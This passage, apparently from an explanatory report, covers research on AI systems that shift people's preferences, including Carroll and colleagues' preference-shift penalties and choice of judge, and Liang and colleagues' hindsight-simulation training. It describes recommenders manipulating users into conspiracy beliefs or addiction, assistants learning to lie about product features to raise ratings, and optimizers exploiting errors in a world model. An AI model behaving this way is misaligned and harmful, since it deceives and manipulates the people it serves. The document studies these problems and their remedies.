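Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent, which put it below even that of the unpenalized myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement probably would not. The bottom row also shows that items were worth 6.21 by users' initial preferences but only 5.28 by the preferences they had when choosing. The recommender therefore satisfied users' initial preferences better than their later ones, which is an improvement only if the initial preferences should take priority.

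The penalized myopic recommender did better than the unpenalized one on all four measures. Still, the researchers describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, because it optimizes each step's penalized score without planning for how users' preferences will change later.

### Training against an estimate

A real service would have to train the recommender on users simulated by the learned model and compute the penalty from that model's estimates. Carroll and colleagues tested this too, using long-horizon training. The next table compares each recommender's true sum with the learned model's estimate of that sum.

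| Recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the users themselves | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No penalty, trained in the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty, trained on the users themselves | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| With penalty, trained in the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training in the learned model worked well here. The penalized recommender reached a true sum of 15.52, close to the 16.05 it reached with direct access to users, while the unpenalized one reached 3.36. The estimates also ranked the penalized recommender higher in both cases, so a developer who used them only to choose between the two would have chosen correctly.

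The estimates overrated the recommenders that shifted users most. The estimated unpenalized sums were 8.91 and 7.17, the second more than double the true value. Most of that error came from the natural-preference term. For the unpenalized recommender trained in the learned model, the true value under natural preferences was −1.83, but the estimate was 1.48, so items that were harmful to these users were scored as mildly good. In separate tests, the researchers found that counterfactual preferences were generally harder to estimate than future or initial ones. They attributed this to the imprecise estimate of each user's starting point and to the change of recommender.

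An error that leaves the ranking intact does little harm in a one-off comparison. Training is riskier because it searches through a huge number of policies for the one with the highest estimate, and a policy can have a high estimate because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose 100 policies are all truly worth 10, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will then be about 15. Searching through more policies raises the winner's estimate but not its true value, which is another instance of Goodhart's law.

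A learned user model's errors tend to be largest for histories unlike those in its training data, and a recommender that shifts users' preferences in new ways creates such histories. The recommender also produces part of the evidence used to estimate preferences. If every item on a slate is gossip, the user has to choose gossip, and the choice gives almost no evidence about whether they still like cooking. A recommender could learn to lower its penalty by showing slates that hide a shift, without changing the user's actual preferences.

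The paper's figures show a small sign of this problem. Of the two penalized recommenders, the one trained on the users themselves had the higher true score, 16.05 compared with 15.52 for the one trained against the learned model. The learned model's estimates reversed that order, at 14.87 and 15.15 respectively. The difference is minor, and these were small recommenders choosing among six types of slate. A stronger optimizer with more choices would have more chances to find the model's mistakes.

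Developers now routinely train recommenders against learned models of users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a small language model that learns to recommend from a larger model's scores, which predict how a particular user would respond. The scores correlated with users' ratings at 0.70, so they accounted for about half of the variation. They were accurate enough for the small model to perform about as well as much larger ones, but they still contain a lot of error that further training could exploit.

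### The assumed choice model

Everything the method infers about preferences depends on the choice model. Carroll and colleagues argue that some assumption about how people choose is almost unavoidable. Without one, the network would have to infer what people want, how their wants change and how those wants lead to choices from the choices alone. They add that earlier work on preference shifts assumed much more, since it specified the whole process by which users change.

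They also tested a choice model that was wrong about how randomly users choose in different parts of the circle. The network's estimates stayed close to the best achievable when the error was moderate, but got worse when it was larger. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less well, so a developer could notice the problem in real data and use that data to improve the model.

The researchers acknowledge that this check is limited because different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices. A person may click a gossip clip because they like gossip or because it is at the top of the screen. Under a choice model that ignores position, every such click counts as evidence that they like gossip. People also choose in different ways. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) ran movie simulations with several choice models and compared the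 results with what users watched of their own accord. They concluded that a single model for everyone is too naive and that simulations need models suited to different kinds of user.

In the simulation, the researchers could compare estimated preferences with true ones, but with real people they could compare only predicted and actual choices. They argue that if a model predicts behaviour well, that still justifies some confidence in its estimates of preferences, and that their method needs only data that services already hold. They also concede that "preferences" may be too strong a word, because the quantity they estimate explains what a person picks at a given moment and may miss what the person wants in the long run.

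### A random feed as the natural state

Random slates still shift people's preferences, as they did in the simulated news service. Here they moved most users from around 130 degrees towards 80, a large shift that occurred because the researchers had made preferences near 80 degrees attractive to users. On a real platform, a random feed would draw on whatever creators had uploaded, and creators make what earlier recommenders rewarded. Many people would also stop using the platform.

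Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but the execution lacking. They object mainly that some users like how a recommender has changed them, and a comparison with random slates can't reveal this. They want systems to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning what people would like their own preferences to be. A service could ask users before showing them something likely to change their tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers. They admit that a recommender might then manipulate the meta-preferences instead.

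A chronological feed is another possible baseline. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models one in which each account a user follows gets attention in proportion to how much it posts. Many people have used feeds like this, so it is easier to defend as normal than random slates. But the paper has no data on who follows whom, and counts a user as following any account they engaged with in the previous period. If a recommender had introduced the user to that account, its influence would carry over into the baseline.

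Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, leave the baseline open because they think it depends on the setting. For a teaching system, the right comparison might be a human tutor. They also replace the penalty with a cap. If $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$ and $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy, the gap at each step is

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

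where $d$ is some measure of distance. The gap may never exceed a fixed limit, and the total over time may not exceed a budget. A recommender under a cap can't buy a large shift with enough engagement, as it can under a penalty. The formula compares averages, however, so a system equally likely to push a person to either of two opposite extremes could pass. The proposal is theoretical and has no experiments. Kanwal and Tran also concede that comparison with no intervention goes wrong where a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction, and intervention would help.

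### Learning that people want

Like a counterfactual reward function, the penalty discourages welcome changes. If the gossip in the video example were classical music that the user was delighted to have discovered, every number in the table would stay the same, and the recommender would still learn to avoid the music.

This matters in shopping, where people often don't know what they want until they have looked around. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a test called CoShop, in which simulated shoppers form some of their preferences only in response to what an assistant does. Leading language models failed to help the shoppers form these preferences, even though each one took only a single suitable action to settle. An assistant that did help would be penalized, because the new preferences count as a shift from the initial ones.

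Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalize some harmless recommenders. They present this as deliberate caution. Existing systems have no penalty for changing people, and they think almost any reasonable penalty would be better than none. Developers could add more safe shifts to the list, but they would have to specify each one in advance, and the most valuable things people learn are often ones that nobody thought to list.

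Two years later, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), written by several of the same researchers, concludes that scoring a system by natural preferences gives up on helping people improve more than they would have anyway, and can still reward unwanted influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and he would hate it if he became one. Left alone, he would keep the ambition, so by his natural preferences the best thing an assistant can do is push him into poetry, even though he would then be miserable. The 2022 objective also counts his actual preferences, so its outcome would depend on how the two are weighted.

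### Evidence from real people

Nobody appears to have published a test of this penalty on real users or on a conversational assistant. Most related work uses simulations. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) balances clicks against harmful content as users' interests change, but tests its policies on partly synthetic movie data. *SimRec* (2026) trains a shopping agent on users simulated by a language model and leaves evaluation with real users to future work. Facebook's *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* includes a test on a large live video recommender, but of a different remedy, reducing users' exposure to some content.

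A field experiment on a short-video platform shows that a forecast can be badly wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign of sleep reminders meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75 percent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. The researchers think this happened because people liked the promoted content, and the recommender learned from their response and changed what it showed. A model of users alone would miss such an effect, because the effect also depends on how the recommender updates.

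For assistants, the closest evidence concerns beliefs rather than preferences. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question with a chat assistant, which in some conditions had a hidden aim. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Language models' predictions of the change correlated with the actual change at only about 0.3 to 0.5, and some models consistently overestimated or underestimated it. A penalty based on a model that underestimates change would be too small. Penalizing manipulative language instead wouldn't solve this, because the study found that scores from existing manipulation detectors did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

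An assistant would also need a baseline. Random slates have no obvious counterpart in conversation, because an assistant that replied at random would be useless. The plain catalogue could again be the baseline for the television shop, but someone who asks for advice about a career or an illness has no catalogue to browse. Developers would have to decide whether the fair comparison is with a friend's advice, a professional's advice or no advice.

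## Which version of a person should judge

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. A designer who could measure Alice's preferences perfectly at both moments would still have to decide which ones the assistant should serve. The assistant may also have caused the change in her preferences. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, it can earn more reward by easing her worries about her health so that she really is satisfied with the fast food.

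Every design that screens out influence on preferences chooses which version of a person should judge. Current-reward-function optimization relies on the person as they are now. A counterfactual reward function relies on a version of the person the system never influenced. The penalty on preference shifts combines several versions of the person. A rating collected after the outcome comes from a person the system may already have changed.

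### A model in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has a family of reward functions instead:

$$\langle \mathcal{S},\ \Theta,\ \mathcal{A},\ \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle.$$

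Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions and $\Theta$ the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes any beliefs, moods, preferences or other mental factors that affect how the person evaluates an action. The definition is this broad because current methods for learning rewards from feedback can't cleanly separate what people want from what they believe or feel. Under the transition rule $\mathcal{T}$, actions can change the person as well as the world.

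A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total when $R_\theta$ scores every step. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. The designer then has to choose which state's scores count, and that choice determines which kinds of influence the system will learn.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

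In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. Each version of Bob scores the two actions differently.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

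The next table adds up the scores over four steps, starting with the original Bob.

| Who scores each step | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 40 | −400 |
| Converted Bob | −400 | 400 |
| Bob as he is at that step | 40 | 200 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 40 | 400 |

The first two rows disagree about which policy is better, so the process is normatively ambiguous. The third row uses what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward objective:

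$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because Bob still has his original outlook when he scores it. Each later one earns 100. Over two steps, converting him brings in 0 and leaving him alone brings in 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so from then on the system does better by converting him. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

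Replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$ gives the initial reward objective, in which Bob as he was at the first step scores everything. If he starts with his original outlook, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovered, it would convert him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a client's preferences at the start and then train it to satisfy them over many conversations. If the client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he can repeat the locked-in preference.

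Optimizing for a person's initial preferences doesn't even keep those preferences from changing. Parfit's would-be poet starts out wanting to write poetry, so a system with this objective pushes him to become a poet. He then hates it, and by his new preferences every further step as a poet is worth −10.

### Can one self's points be compared with another's?

A defender of real-time reward could argue that, if the numbers are right, converting Bob is best because he gains more afterwards than he loses at the start. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes 100 points from one version of Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other. If the original Bob knew how the system added up the scores, he could block the conversion by reporting a loss of 1,000. The converted Bob could then report a larger gain, and the two could keep raising their figures without limit.

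They also construct a case where both versions of a person prefer inaction, but influencing the person produces more real-time reward. The original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. The influenced person scores each option 20 points higher, with inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. This is a serious problem for any system trained on satisfaction ratings, because it can gain by turning people into more generous raters even when no version of them wants that.

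### The same numbers with a different story

The payoffs and transitions in Bob's example don't show that the converted Bob's opinion should be discounted as the product of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same payoffs and transitions, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energized, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

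Many people would side with the original Bob and the energized Diana. No general formula can give both answers, because the two cases are mathematically identical. One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes them different, and the researchers accept that their argument partly depends on this omission. But they doubt that designers could ever write down everything relevant for a system that deals with many kinds of people and situations.

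### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight ways of choosing the judge.

| Objective | Who judges | What influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Changes that raise later scores | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, who scores every step | Changes that leave them approving of what happened | Ignores earlier objections, and converts Bob even if there is only one step |
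| Initial reward | The person at the start | Whatever serves the first preferences | Causes lock-in, and makes the poet miserable |
| Natural-shift reward | The person they would have become without the system | Whatever serves that counterfactual person | Makes the poet miserable, and gives up on improving people beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | None | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
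| Myopic reward | The person now, looking only at the next step | Influence that pays off immediately | Favours clickbait, keeps a converted Bob converted, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Whatever serves that version | The designer has to pick correctly, and the system may still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Changes that every version scores at least as high as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

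Existing training methods can fit more than one row. For example, developers usually train language models on people's comparisons of finished answers. This resembles myopic reward if each answer counts as a step. If each word counts as a step, it resembles final reward, because the rater judges after the whole answer has had its effect. That gives the model a reason to flatter the rater or hide information.

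The last objective, which is the researchers' own proposal, takes its name from Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \geq\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total according to $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making things worse for another. This rule never adds one version's points to another's, so it avoids the problem with real-time reward.

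The rule does allow some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which one, and the system's arbitrary choice could shape the rest of Taylor's life.

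The rule can also approve influence that makes someone feel worse. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so the system can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD recommends this because he would rather drink two units than one whatever his target, even though the anxiety lowers his own score from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

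They worked out the best policies for five small examples: Bob, the poet, Diana, the water drinker and a clickbait recommender. The constrained objective always recommended the default action, and ParetoUD departed from it only for the water drinker. Real-time, final, initial, natural-shift and myopic reward each led to at least one result the researchers considered undesirable. Privileged reward did well or badly depending on which version they picked. The researchers acknowledge that these verdicts are their own moral judgments, and they made up the payoffs. A few invented cases are still enough to show that an objective can fail, though not how often it would fail with real people.

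Carroll and colleagues also assume in their model that the designer already knows every reward function and how each action would change the person. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge.

Carroll and colleagues find the same difficulty in Parfit's work on rational choice. Parfit considered whether a person could assess their life as a whole from no particular moment in it, and concluded that this isn't possible in practice, since every assessment comes from some point in time. He also discussed the view that people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to their future aims, which the researchers consider roughly equivalent to initial reward. Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, proposes taking a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. The researchers think this is real progress,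 but it isn't clear to them how anyone would set the weights for a long series of decisions.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Researchers have disagreed about whether changing how far ahead a system plans can avoid the need to choose a judge. Some recommend short horizons, since a system that never counts later rewards seems to have no reason to change the person who will give them. Others point out that a longer horizon can remove bad influence.

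Carroll and colleagues show that both sides can be right. With a longer horizon, a system can learn forms of influence that take many steps. Influence also has more time to make up for any reward lost in causing it, as Bob's conversion does from the third step. The researchers also prove a result for simple deterministic cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. In these cases, if the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, real-time reward will favour causing the change once the horizon is long enough.

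But a longer horizon makes the score count delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommender less later. A myopic recommender still recommends it, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. The same change could also make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which a myopic system would not learn to do because the payoff comes too late.

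As the horizon lengthens, influencing a person can go from the worse choice to the better one and back again. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on into negative numbers. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem with either and could wrongly conclude that a horizon of 10 was safe.

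It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender might always pick the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It looks only one choice ahead, but its predictions depend on what it will recommend later. If developers keep retraining it on the results of its own choices, and the predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues caution that real recommenders are messier.

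### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Treating inaction as the safe choice, as the cautious objectives do, makes little sense for an AI tutor or therapist, whose job is to change people. Carroll and colleagues agree that beneficial influence may be the main point of such systems. The difficulty is deciding which changes to reward.

The unanimity rule was inspired by a condition from game theory that nobody in a deal should prefer to back out of it. The rule also resembles a proposal from a debate about nudges, small interventions that steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgment afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass that test. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can produce the approval that then justifies it, and proposed that the person should approve both before and after. ParetoUD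 in effect extends this to many steps and to every version the person could become. This protects Bob, but it also lets tired Diana veto her trainer, and a pupil who sees no value in algebra veto the lessons that would have changed their mind.

Kanwal and Tran object that a rule that so often recommends doing nothing makes alignment trivial. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and note that schools and public health campaigns set out to change what people want. Besides their cap on total influence, they propose that a system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, set their short-term wants against their deeper values, or lead them to regret what happened. They also propose that the system should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

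The rule about beliefs could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. The rule takes into account whether what the system tells people is true, which the payoffs leave out. The rule about regret would not protect Bob on its own, since he regrets nothing once he is converted. And because Kanwal and Tran restrict the rule about beliefs to factual errors, it can't be used to judge changes in taste or moral outlook.

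*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn more about what they already want from people whose values really change. A designer can defer to the better-informed preferences of the first group, but the second group's new values are no more informed or rational than their old ones, so the designer has no such reason to prefer them. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems can go wrong by causing illegitimate changes in values or by preventing legitimate ones. By that standard, locking in a person's values is a harm in itself, even if the person never complains.

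One possible test is how a change came about, regardless of its result. A person who decides to learn to enjoy opera, goes to performances and could stop at any time has directed the change, unlike someone who comes to love opera under pressure from a group that punishes dissent. A recommender's users often fall between these cases, because they didn't set out to change but nobody forced them to keep watching. The test also depends on what people know in advance, since a person can freely choose an experience without realizing how it will change them.

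The dynamic-reward model cannot directly express such a test because its reward functions score actions, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding people's wishes about their own preferences to the model. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, had already called for a research field to study these wishes, including how people want their preferences to change. They distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation.

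Developers face a version of this problem whenever a person's feedback changes over time. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), training should give more weight to the later answers if the person has thought harder about a moral question, but use methods that tolerate noise if the answers just vary at random. The answers alone may not show which is happening. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether AI companions should cater to what users want now or challenge them for their long-term good. Researchers haven't agreed on a general answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

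Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition of optimal behaviour will work for people whose preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic about defining acceptable behaviour. People help friends and relatives whose wants change without a theory of which wants should take priority, and societies make collective decisions despite proofs that no voting rule has every desirable property. The comparison with friends is only partly encouraging, because a training algorithm needs a score to maximize and friends don't learn to help that way. Carroll and colleagues leave open how to score "acceptable" behaviour. Kanwal and Tran suggest matching the effort to the risk, so that a system with brief and limited influence may need only a simple model of what its users want, while one that stays with a person for years should meet stricter requirements.

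## Hindsight feedback: judging advice by its real or simulated consequences

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has not yet used the product, so they base the rating partly on a prediction of how the purchase will turn out. That prediction depends largely on what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues argue that training on immediate ratings goes wrong because the assistant can raise its score by making people too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows the evaluator a simulated outcome of the advice before asking for a judgment.

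### Foresight value and hindsight value

The method rests on a model with two phases. Until time $k$, a person talks with the assistant. After that, the person acts, for instance by buying something. Write $s_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$, including facts the person can't see, and $a_t$ for the person's action. The reward $r$ depends on both and on the person's preferences $\theta$. If the story runs for $N$ more steps, its hindsight value is

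$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t;\theta),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Let $z_k$ be the person's state of mind when the chat ends, and let $EU(s_k,z_k)$ be the expected value of $U$ if the world is in state $s_k$ and the person acts on that state of mind. The person doesn't know $s_k$, so at the end of the chat they can only average over what they believe. This gives the foresight value:

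$$\overrightarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s_k\sim b(\cdot\mid z_k)}\big[EU(s_k,z_k)\big].$$

Here $b$ is the person's belief about the world, which the chat has shaped. The expected hindsight value takes the odds from a world model instead, which is a model that simulates what happens after an action:

$$\overleftarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s_k\sim P^W(\cdot\mid z^W)}\big[EU(s_k,z_k)\big].$$

$P^W$ is the world model's estimate of the state of the world, and $z^W$ is the information the model has. The customer's state of mind appears inside $EU$ in both formulas because what people believe affects what they buy. In the second formula, however, the customer's beliefs no longer affect the estimate of how well the purchase will serve them.

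Suppose a television's listing leaves out its resolution, and 30 percent of such sets have 8K. A customer who needs 8K gains 1 from a suitable set, loses 1 on an unsuitable one and gets 0 for buying nothing. An honest assistant says the resolution isn't listed, and the customer buys nothing. A dishonest one says the set has 8K, which makes the customer 95 percent sure of it.

| Message | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value, message hidden from world model | Hindsight value, world model believes the message |
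|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The resolution isn't listed" | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "It has 8K" | Buys | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

Hindsight feedback punishes the lie that foresight feedback rewards, but only if the world model's estimate of the television doesn't depend on the assistant's message. If the world model uses the message as evidence, the original problem returns.

### From the conversation to the update

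In the training experiments, a large language model plays the customer. One round goes as follows:

1. The simulated customer has a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talks to the chatbots of two different stores.
2. After each conversation, the customer reasons in writing and then chooses one of three items or buys nothing.
3. The world model simulates the result, such as whether the item meets the requirement.
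4. The customer considers the conversations and the results together and says which store gave better service.
5. A training algorithm uses these comparisons to make the assistant more likely to write the kind of answer that wins.

Training on immediate feedback skips the third step. The researchers tried two algorithms for the fifth step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a reward model trained on the comparisons, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons.

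Developers could instead wait until real customers have used what they bought. Liang and colleagues simulate the results because letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice in order to collect a rating is expensive and, in some settings, unethical. They suggest the approach could extend beyond shopping. In one of their examples, a user asks for code to fit a curve to data. An evaluator may prefer the curve that passes through every point, without realising that it will predict new points badly. Testing the code on new data before asking for a judgment would reveal the mistake.

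### What the proof covers

A theorem in the paper's appendix covers how far ahead the evaluator has to see. It assumes that rewards are bounded and that the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose the better of two histories when the gap in value is larger. They prefer a history worth $R$ to one worth $R'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(R-R'))$, where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the better history. Under these assumptions, showing the evaluator a large enough number $N$ of future steps brings their feedback as close as desired, in probability, to the feedback of someone who has seen the whole future. Immediate feedback is the case $N=0$.

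A limited view can be enough because of discounting. If no reward is larger than 1 in size and $\gamma$ is 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps changes the total by less than 0.05. With $\beta=1$, leaving those steps out changes the evaluator's chance of preferring one history to another by no more than about 2 percentage points. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, as it should be for someone who cares about the distant future, the evaluator has to see many more steps.

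The theorem concerns how far ahead the evaluator sees. Protection against manipulation comes from a separate condition in the main text, which requires that the world model's information not depend on what the assistant said. Developers can meet this condition by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model then gives the assistant no reason to manipulate it.

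An assistant can still benefit from an error it cannot change. If the world model wrongly assumes that every television above $1,500 has 8K, no message will strengthen that assumption, but recommending expensive sets will produce good simulated results. This is reward hacking, and hiding the conversation doesn't prevent it.

The condition is also much easier to meet in a shop than elsewhere. The customer picks one of four options, so the simulator needs only that choice as input. When someone asks an assistant for a business plan, they will carry out the plan itself, so a simulator can't predict the result without reading it. A persuasive plan may then sway the simulator as easily as it sways the user.

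The evaluator, unlike the world model, sees the conversation, so charm can still raise a rating. But the evaluator now also knows an unwelcome fact about the purchase, which can lower it.

### Results in training

The researchers used two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the outcomes. The researchers trained each assistant on 10,000 comparisons and tested it on 1,200 other shopping scenarios.

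For Llama-2-7B trained with PPO on immediate feedback, average satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. Using hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. DPO with hindsight also gave a true utility of 0.18, which is only a little better than buying nothing, which scores 0.

These results come from partial hindsight, in which the customer gets limited information about the outcome. The researchers also tried oracle hindsight, which gives the customer full information, and found little difference. They conclude that the main problem in their setting was mistaken prediction rather than incomplete information. The setting favours that conclusion, because each customer has one essential requirement and learning about the purchased item usually settles whether the advice was good.

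Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked more closely at what immediate feedback had taught the assistants. They made three versions of the assistant's private product information about the cheapest item in each of the 1,200 scenarios. One listed the item as having the feature the customer wanted, one listed it as lacking the feature, and one left the feature out. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the item had the feature.

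| What the assistant's information said | Before training on immediate feedback | After |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate what it treated as true. Those estimates changed much less than its claims did, so they think training made the model less committed to reporting the truth without making it much more confused about what the truth was. This supports the explanation behind RLHS, that the assistants had the information they needed to be honest but the rating gave them an incentive not to use it.

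False claims increased most when the product information did not cover the feature in question. A world model also has the least information in these cases. If the simulator has no more information than the assistant, it can only guess whether the television has 8K, and the quality of the feedback depends on that guess.

Liang and colleagues find in their theoretical analysis that hindsight reduces misalignment even if the outcomes come from the AI system's own world model. That is encouraging for developers of the most capable systems, who have no stronger model to simulate outcomes with. But in the shopping experiments the simulator only had to judge whether a product matched a requirement, so the results provide little evidence about how well a simulator could predict the consequences of medical or career advice.

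The researchers repeated the work in two more settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and again found that hindsight feedback improved on immediate feedback. Both settings share the shop's structure. Each restaurant or course has eight attributes, such as whether the pasta is fresh or who reviews the final project, and each attribute is good, bad or unspecified. The new settings therefore vary the subject of the advice more than the kind of consequences it has.

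Some of the effects carried over to other tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, the assistants trained with hindsight did better than those trained on immediate feedback, although both had been trained only to advise customers. In the version published in July 2026, Liang and colleagues added two more benchmarks, HaluEval and TrustLLM, and found the same pattern.

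### The study with human shoppers

In the online study, each of the 200 participants worked through one shopping scenario with one assistant. Half used a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with DPO on partial hindsight feedback. Participants could ask about the required feature, ask about the price or make a decision.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
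|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most useful to a company considering the method. Customers who had not yet seen the outcome were about as happy with the honest assistant as with the misleading one. Individual ratings typically varied by about a point, so a gap of 0.05 between groups of about 100 people is no evidence of a real difference. In the simulations, by contrast, honesty had reduced satisfaction considerably.

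Immediate ratings were also more informative for the hindsight-trained assistant. Its customers who gave higher ratings straight after the chat tended to have made better purchases, while the researchers found no significant relationship among customers of the other assistant. Ratings can be a reasonable guide to quality, but they can become less reliable once an assistant is trained to raise them.

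The study provides good evidence that training on simulated outcomes can help real people, since neither assistant had received human feedback. Its main weakness is that it used only ten scenarios. The researchers had generated the assistants' replies in advance, so participants in the same scenario chose from the same set. The large sample reliably shows how people react to those replies, but it tells us much less about how the two assistants would compare over thousands of other conversations. For example, the drop in the rate of false claims from 80 percent to zero is based on just those ten scenarios.

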